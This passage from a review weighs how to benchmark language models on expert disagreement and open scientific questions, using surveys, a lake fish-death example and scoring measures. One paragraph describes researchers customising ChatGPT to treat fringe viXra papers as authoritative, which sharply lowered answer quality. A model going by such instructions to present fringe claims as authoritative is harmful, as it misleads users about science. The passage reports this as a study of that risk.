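| Chandak and colleagues | Which acceptable treatment to recommend | One generic physician, ten times | Median entropy of 0 for 11 of 12 models; 0.855 for the panel |
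| Pizzochero and Dellaferrera | Whether science describes reality | Each real participant | Standard deviation 12 to 15 points lower |
| Shi and Haupt | Philosophical positions | Each real participant | 65–83% of the human standard deviation |
| Graham and colleagues | Optimism about the economy | Each real participant, with earlier answers if available | 75% |
| Iadisernia and Camassa | Future inflation, growth and unemployment | 2,368 invented economists | 4–26% |
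| *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* | Conditions and practices at work | Six real specialists, or a whole group | No comparable figure |

ValuePrism used a different test from the others, so its figure, the worst of the group, is not directly comparable. It assigned its models the same physician role in every run, so nothing in the prompt would cause their answers to vary. Giving each run a different physician's profile would make the result comparable.

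The physicians disagree mainly about values. Two doctors can agree on a baby's chances of survival and still disagree about whether to continue treatment, and no later event would prove either right. In this case, a model can be compared only with the panel's answers, but that comparison doesn't settle whether the model should give advice in the same proportions.

Forecasters disagree about facts that everyone will eventually know, so researchers can check a model against both the experts and the outcome. The two checks can give different results, as they did for GPT-4o. A narrow spread can mislead even when the average is accurate. The simulated forecasts of the following year's inflation typically differed from each other by a few hundredths of a percentage point but missed the true figure by nearly a whole point on average, so anyone who took their agreement as a sign of confidence would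 have been badly misled. The human forecasters' spread was also much smaller than their average error, but it was about six times as wide as the model's.

Some of the security specialists gave different answers because their workplaces differed, not because they disagreed. If one team's centre runs around the clock and another's closes at night, their answers should differ, and both are correct. A model that misses such variation lacks information about workplaces, which is a different failing from suppressing a minority opinion. The CFOs' optimism reflects a mix of their forecasts, their temperament and what they see in their own companies.

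Very little of this evidence concerns open empirical questions in science. The economic forecasts come closest, because evidence will settle them, but they predict published statistics and don't compare explanations of how something works. ValuePrism's reviewers removed cases that depended on clinical evidence. The physicists' survey did ask scientists, but mostly about questions that no experiment could settle, such as whether electrons exist independently of our theories. One of its statements predicts that the best current theories in physics will be largely refuted, but only over "the next centuries". None of these studies asked scientists about a current dispute in their own field, such as what dark matter is made of, and compared their answers with a model's.

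## Whether the measures carry over to scientific disputes

Measures of distributional pluralism score a model on how closely its answers match the spread of people's answers. That works for a question about library fines, where the aim is to find out what a town thinks. But a scientific question can have a right answer, and if most people get it wrong, a model scores well by giving the wrong answer as often as they do.

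### Popularity and truth

The flat-Earth survey described earlier, with its 80/10/10 split, is the simplest example of this objection. A model that always answers "round" has a total variation distance of 0.2 from the survey responses. It can reduce that distance only by sometimes denying or doubting that the Earth is round.

Wagner and Abend argue that the underlying mistake is to confuse how many people believe something with how likely it is to be true. They find the same confusion among machine learning researchers who call a model well calibrated when its probabilities match the shares of human annotators who chose each label.

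The share of experts who hold a view can differ from the probability that the view is correct, even when the majority is right. If many people judge a question independently and their errors are random, the majority's share understates its chance of being correct. Suppose each expert has a 60 percent chance of picking the right one of two answers. The majority will be right about 85 percent of the time on a panel of 25, and about 98 percent of the time on a panel of 101. But scientists rarely err independently, because they read the same papers and use the same instruments, so a 60 percent majority could be more or less than 60 percent likely to be right.

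The shape of the Earth is an easy case because the evidence has settled it. On an open question, the spread of informed opinion is useful information. A student can learn from it that the textbook explanation has serious rivals, and a funding agency can use it as a reason to support more than one line of research.

A model can also report the spread of specialist opinion without adopting it. "Sixty percent of specialists favour this explanation" is a claim about specialists, and it can be true even if the explanation is false. The objection applies to a model that assigns each hypothesis a probability in proportion to its support among specialists, or that asserts each hypothesis in the same proportion of conversations.

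### A worked example

Suppose fish are dying in a lake, and a panel of biologists is asked for the main cause. Sixty percent blame a parasite, 30 percent low oxygen and 10 percent a pesticide. After the panel answers, an experiment finds that the deaths stop in parts of the lake treated for the parasite. A model that has read the results gives the three causes probabilities of 90, 8 and 2 percent.

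The table compares this model with one that copies the panel and one that spreads its probability evenly. The last three columns show the Brier score for each possible outcome. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the probability given to each cause and its actual value, which is 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others. Lower is better in every column.

| Model's probabilities | Total variation from the panel | Score if parasite | Score if low oxygen | Score if pesticide |
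|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has read the experiment: 90/8/2 | 0.30 | 0.017 | 1.66 | 1.78 |
| Copies the panel: 60/30/10 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| Spreads evenly | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

If the parasite is the cause, the model that read the experiment has by far the best squared-error score. But it ranks last on total variation, below even the model that was given no information about the lake.

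One result can't show that the model was right to be so confident. If low oxygen turns out to be the cause, the model's score is about twice as bad as the panel's. Over many similar questions, the 90/8/2 forecasts would score better than forecasts copied from the panel's split only if the favoured hypothesis proved right more than about 75 percent of the time.

Some evidence suggests that models do move too far. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, tested models on biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug makes a gene less active in a type of cancer cell. An experiment had already tested each hypothesis, but the model saw only the results of up to 16 other experiments, of varying relevance. It then stated the probability that the hypothesis was true.

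Half the hypotheses were true, and the score counted only the squared error on the hypothesis itself, so always answering 50 percent would score 0.25. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do significantly better than that. They gave a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one about three times in four, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Models also tended to change their probabilities by more than new results justified. Training a smaller open model on the task lowered its score to 0.177.

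This kind of test avoids rewarding popular errors, but it needs questions with known answers and doesn't measure whether a model knows what scientists think.

The simplest solution is to ask the model separately about the cause and about the specialists' views. The model in the example could answer 90/8/2 to the first question and 60/30/10 to the second. Researchers could score the second answer against the panel immediately and the first once the cause is known.

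### Who counts as an expert

A panel of experts needs a rule for who belongs on it. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) report the NLP Community Metasurvey, a survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that produced language models. They counted anyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. They calculated that 6,323 people qualified, of whom 327, or about 5 percent, completed the survey.

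A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 5 points, but this sample was not random. Many respondents found the survey through Twitter. Americans made up 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of the members of the field's professional association, while people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8 percent of respondents and 26 percent of members.

These imbalances matter because opinion varied by region and employer. Overall, 51 percent of respondents agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Agreement was 61 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Europe, so an American panel and a European one would have had opposite majorities. Among academics, 82 percent thought private companies had too much influence on the field, compared with 58 percent of people working in industry.

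Job titles can be an even less precise guide to expertise than publication records. In *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement* (2018), Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues surveyed climate scientists, among other groups. Of the climate scientists, 23 percent reported expertise in atmospheric science and 44 percent in biology, mainly ecology. An ecologist may know a great deal about how warming affects forests and much less about how clouds affect warming, so the right panel of experts depends on the question.

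Experts also judge each other's competence, and their standards vary between fields. In the same survey, climate scientists were more inclined than astrophysicists to doubt that experts who rejected the dominant view were as well informed as others. Beebe and colleagues suggest that this is unsurprising in a field where ideological pundits pose as experts. If researchers chose panels by asking scientists to nominate well-informed colleagues, the climate panel might look more united partly because scientists nominated fewer dissenters.

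Some selection of panel members is unavoidable, as Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) show in *Large language models eroding science understanding*. They argue that scientists learn what not to read through years of personal contact with colleagues, and that language models lack this contact. Their test used viXra, a website for papers outside the scientific mainstream. People who post there are usually qualified scientists who write in the standard style, so requiring a degree or a list of papers would not keep them off a panel.

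Two physicists each chose ten viXra papers, one on gravitational waves and the other on the fine-structure constant, a number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. The researchers gave each set to a customised version of ChatGPT 5.1 and told it to treat the papers as authoritative and not compare them with mainstream work. The physicists marked the answers from the customised and standard versions out of ten. On gravitational waves, the standard version averaged 7.9 and the customised one 1.4. The non-physicists on the team needed the physicists' help to tell which answers were wrong.

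This doesn't show that ordinary chatbots repeat fringe physics, and the standard version's marks suggest that it mostly doesn't. But the choice of sources can determine a benchmark's result. If researchers had built a list of "expert viewpoints" from those 20 papers, the customised version would have had excellent coverage.

Experts may also disagree more about how to mark answers to open questions. The two physicists' marks for the standard version differed by more than two points on only one question, which asked whether a deeper law of physics could explain the fine-structure constant. The expert answer was "we don't know yet". ChatGPT replied that nobody had explained it but that a deeper theory probably would. One physicist gave this answer six and the other gave it ten.

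### Small panels and moving targets

Only a few people know enough to answer some research questions, so panels are often tiny. If biologists in general split 60/30/10 over the lake, a random panel of 12 would differ from that split by an average total variation distance of about 0.15, and there is a 28 percent chance that nobody on the panel would blame the pesticide.

Agreement in a small panel can be misleading too. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), researchers had three experts assess each of 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes tumours in mice also causes human breast cancer. At least two of the three agreed on 92 percent of the multiple-choice answers. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.34. Even if three raters chose at random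 among three options, at least two would agree 78 percent of the time.

The researchers then checked whether adding a model's answers to the experts' reduced the overall agreement. GPT-5's did not, so they judged GPT-5 indistinguishable from the experts. This test has the flat-Earth problem on a smaller scale, because a model that noticed an error all three experts had missed would have done worse.

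Counting papers avoids the need for a panel but creates other problems. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) examines high-temperature superconductivity, in which materials conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory can't explain. Physicists have argued about the cause since the 1980s. The researchers took the most-cited tenth of about 180,000 papers on superconductivity and had a language model score, from 0 to 5, how strongly each paper supported each of nine possible mechanisms. The model found support for at least one mechanism in 5,446 papers.

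Support for competing explanations of high-temperature superconductivity shifted whenever physicists discovered a new family of materials. The standard explanation, vibrations of the crystal lattice, dominated early on but lost support to several rivals after the discovery of superconductors containing copper and oxygen. The later discovery of magnesium diboride strengthened the case for vibrations again. The favoured mechanism also depended on the material, so a benchmark question about the cause of high-temperature superconductivity in general would combine several disputes.

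The results also depended on how much weight each paper received. Cheng and colleagues tried giving more weight to papers that had many citations or used newer techniques. With their settings, a technique introduced 20 years earlier than another counts for 37 percent as much. For the copper-oxygen materials, this raised support for a mechanism involving waves in the density of electric charge. There are good reasons to favour newer techniques, but other weights would have given other results. The researchers acknowledge that even they could hardly agree completely on how to interpret the literature.

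Even with perfect weights, these figures would not show how opinion is distributed among scientists. A scientist who writes 50 papers counts 50 times, and the average paper supported 1.8 mechanisms, whereas total variation assumes that each person picks one answer. The researchers also warn that how often a claim appears in the literature does not establish whether it is true.

### Experts who misjudge their own field

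The NLP survey also asked respondents to predict how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. On average, respondents predicted 47 percent would agree, but only 17 percent did. They also underestimated support for the opposing view that some problems would require ideas from linguistics.

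The respondents who were "completely confident" in their predictions were the least accurate, with an average error of 20.9 points, compared with 18.5 points for those who were "slightly confident".

A few senior scientists' impressions of a field therefore can't replace a survey of it in a benchmark. Models may also misjudge opinion in a field, because they learn about it from papers and public arguments, where some opinions are much more prominent than others. A model that estimated 47 percent for the statement about scaling would have matched what researchers believed about their colleagues, but missed their colleagues' actual views by 30 points.

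The survey ran in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and opinion in the field may have changed greatly since. Michael and colleagues describe their results as "descriptive, not prescriptive" because a majority vote can't resolve the issues. A model whose answers differ from the 2022 majority today might lack information about the field, or it might reflect what researchers learned in the next four years.

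### Settled questions and false balance

A benchmark that rewards models for presenting several views could encourage false balance on settled questions. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces false balance to the respectable journalistic habit of giving both sides, which works for opinions but not for facts.

Models seem to reject the most obvious falsehoods without being told to. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), six models rated their agreement with the claim that the Earth is flat, and their average answers were between −1.91 and −2 on a scale from −2 to 2. But all six also disagreed that the global distribution of wealth is fair, a question that evidence alone can't settle. So a firm answer from every model doesn't show that a question is settled.

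*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution, varying how much doubt the user expressed. None of them shifted to false balance when the user was more sceptical. On climate change, strong scepticism roughly tripled Llama 3.1 8B's use of phrases asserting the scientific consensus. Qwen2.5 7B's use of them rose less, and Mistral 7B's barely changed.

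Other results were less reassuring. When users repeated myths about vaccines, strong scepticism made Llama's corrections slightly weaker. As users grew more sceptical over five-turn conversations about climate change, Llama corrected myths more firmly but stated basic facts less firmly. Cheon also found that Mistral's internal activity distinguished sceptical users from neutral ones much less clearly than the other models' did, so its answers may have stayed steady only because it barely detected the scepticism.

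Much of this evidence comes from counting phrases, a crude measure of how well an answer handles a question. The multi-turn tests used few questions, and larger models may behave differently. The study also covered only settled science, where holding firm is right. If a user doubts the parasite explanation for the lake and the model responds by asserting it three times as often, it is ignoring a reasonable doubt. A benchmark needs both settled and open questions to test whether a model can tell them apart.

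Specialists should decide which questions to label as settled or open, because other people may misjudge how divided a field is. Beebe and colleagues asked how much experts disagree about climate change, on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (a great deal). Climate scientists averaged 1.0 to 1.2 on two questionnaires, while students averaged 1.7 to 1.8. A model trained mainly on public debate could easily overestimate disagreement as the students did.

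### Distributional measures

For scientific questions, distributional pluralism makes sense only for simulating a panel. If a tenth of the panel blamed a pesticide, a model that answered users this way would tell one in ten of them only that the pesticide was to blame.

Distance measures such as total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence still work if researchers apply them to a different output, the percentages a model states when asked explicitly about a panel's answers. A low distance between those percentages and the panel's actual answers would show that the model can report the state of opinion in a field, but not that its own answers about the subject are sensible.

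A panel's votes also don't show how sure its members are. Suppose every biologist gives the parasite a 60 percent chance of being the main cause, low oxygen 30 percent and the pesticide 10 percent. If a survey asks them to choose one, they all choose the parasite, and the field looks unanimous. If instead 60 percent of them are certain it is the parasite, 30 percent are certain it is low oxygen and 10 percent are certain it is the pesticide, the survey records a 60/30/10 split. The average probabilities are the same in both cases, so they don't distinguish shared uncertainty from confident disagreement.

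### Overton measures

Overton pluralism suits science better. A response can describe all three explanations for the fish deaths, report that most biologists favour the parasite, and add that a recent experiment supports their view. It does not have to present the explanations as equally likely. One of Sorensen and colleagues' tests for a reasonable answer, whether there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, also fits scientific hypotheses well. Their other test, whether a significant part of the population supports it, could admit a popular myth.

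The closest test on an open research question is *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (2025), by Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues. Twelve specialists in high-temperature superconductivity wrote 67 questions, and six AI systems from late 2024 answered them. Nine of the specialists then rated the answers as bad, OK or good without knowing which system had written them. One criterion was "balanced perspective", meaning an answer should present several viewpoints where specialists disagree.

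NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents supplied by the user, got the best ratings for balance. The researchers had given it 1,726 experimental papers and told it to summarise the main points of view. The four systems that relied on their training and web searches did worse, but they had neither the papers nor the instruction, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the difference.

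Even the better answers left out a lot. On one question about a theory, the specialists expected ten lines of evidence, but the best responses mentioned only a few. Some answers cited early results without mentioning that later work had revised them. The specialists also complained that systems confused speculation with accepted findings, and that NotebookLM sometimes presented too many competing views.

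A score that only counts which explanations an answer mentions would miss the last two faults. An answer could mention every explanation and still present a discarded idea as credible. OvertonBench asks people whether an answer represents their view, which has a similar weakness in science because someone who defends a refuted theory may give a low rating to an accurate account of why it failed. A better test would have specialists rate whether an answer describes each hypothesis fairly, including the ones they reject, and whether it describes the state of the evidence accurately.

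Such ratings are hard to obtain and soon out of date. Guo and colleagues note that few people can judge answers at this level, and that newer models had appeared by the time they wrote up the results.

### What a benchmark of open questions would record

Here is what one entry in such a benchmark might contain, using the lake as the example:

| Part of the entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Question | What has been the main cause of fish deaths in this lake since 2024? |
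| Possible answers | Parasite, low oxygen, pesticide, something else, can't say |
| Panel | The rule for inclusion, the number invited and the number who replied |
| Each expert's reply | Specialism, preferred answer, probability for each answer, and an estimate of how colleagues will reply |
| Evidence | The studies available on the day the experts replied |
| Model's reply | Probability for each answer, an estimate of the panel's replies, and a written explanation for a reader |
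| Outcome | The result that would settle the question, and when to expect it |

A fair comparison between a model and experts depends on the date of the evidence available to each. If the model had access to a study that the experts had not seen, researchers can't tell whether a difference in the answers comes from the new evidence or from poor judgement. They could give the model only the earlier studies, but it may have learned about later ones in training. They could also ask the experts again after the new study appears, to see whether the experts' answers move toward the model's.

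The answer options also need care. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) argues that a system limited to "support" and "refute" will misjudge claims on which the evidence is inconclusive, and adds "uncertain" as a third verdict. However, its "refute" category also includes claims that lack evidence. That may suit a fact-checker who expects evidence for every claim, but a benchmark of open questions should separate a hypothesis that has failed a test from one that nobody has tested.

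Many scientific disputes last for decades, so a benchmark made only of famous open problems might never have an outcome to score. Researchers could instead choose disputes that a planned experiment should settle within a year or two, and collect experts' and models' answers before the results come out.
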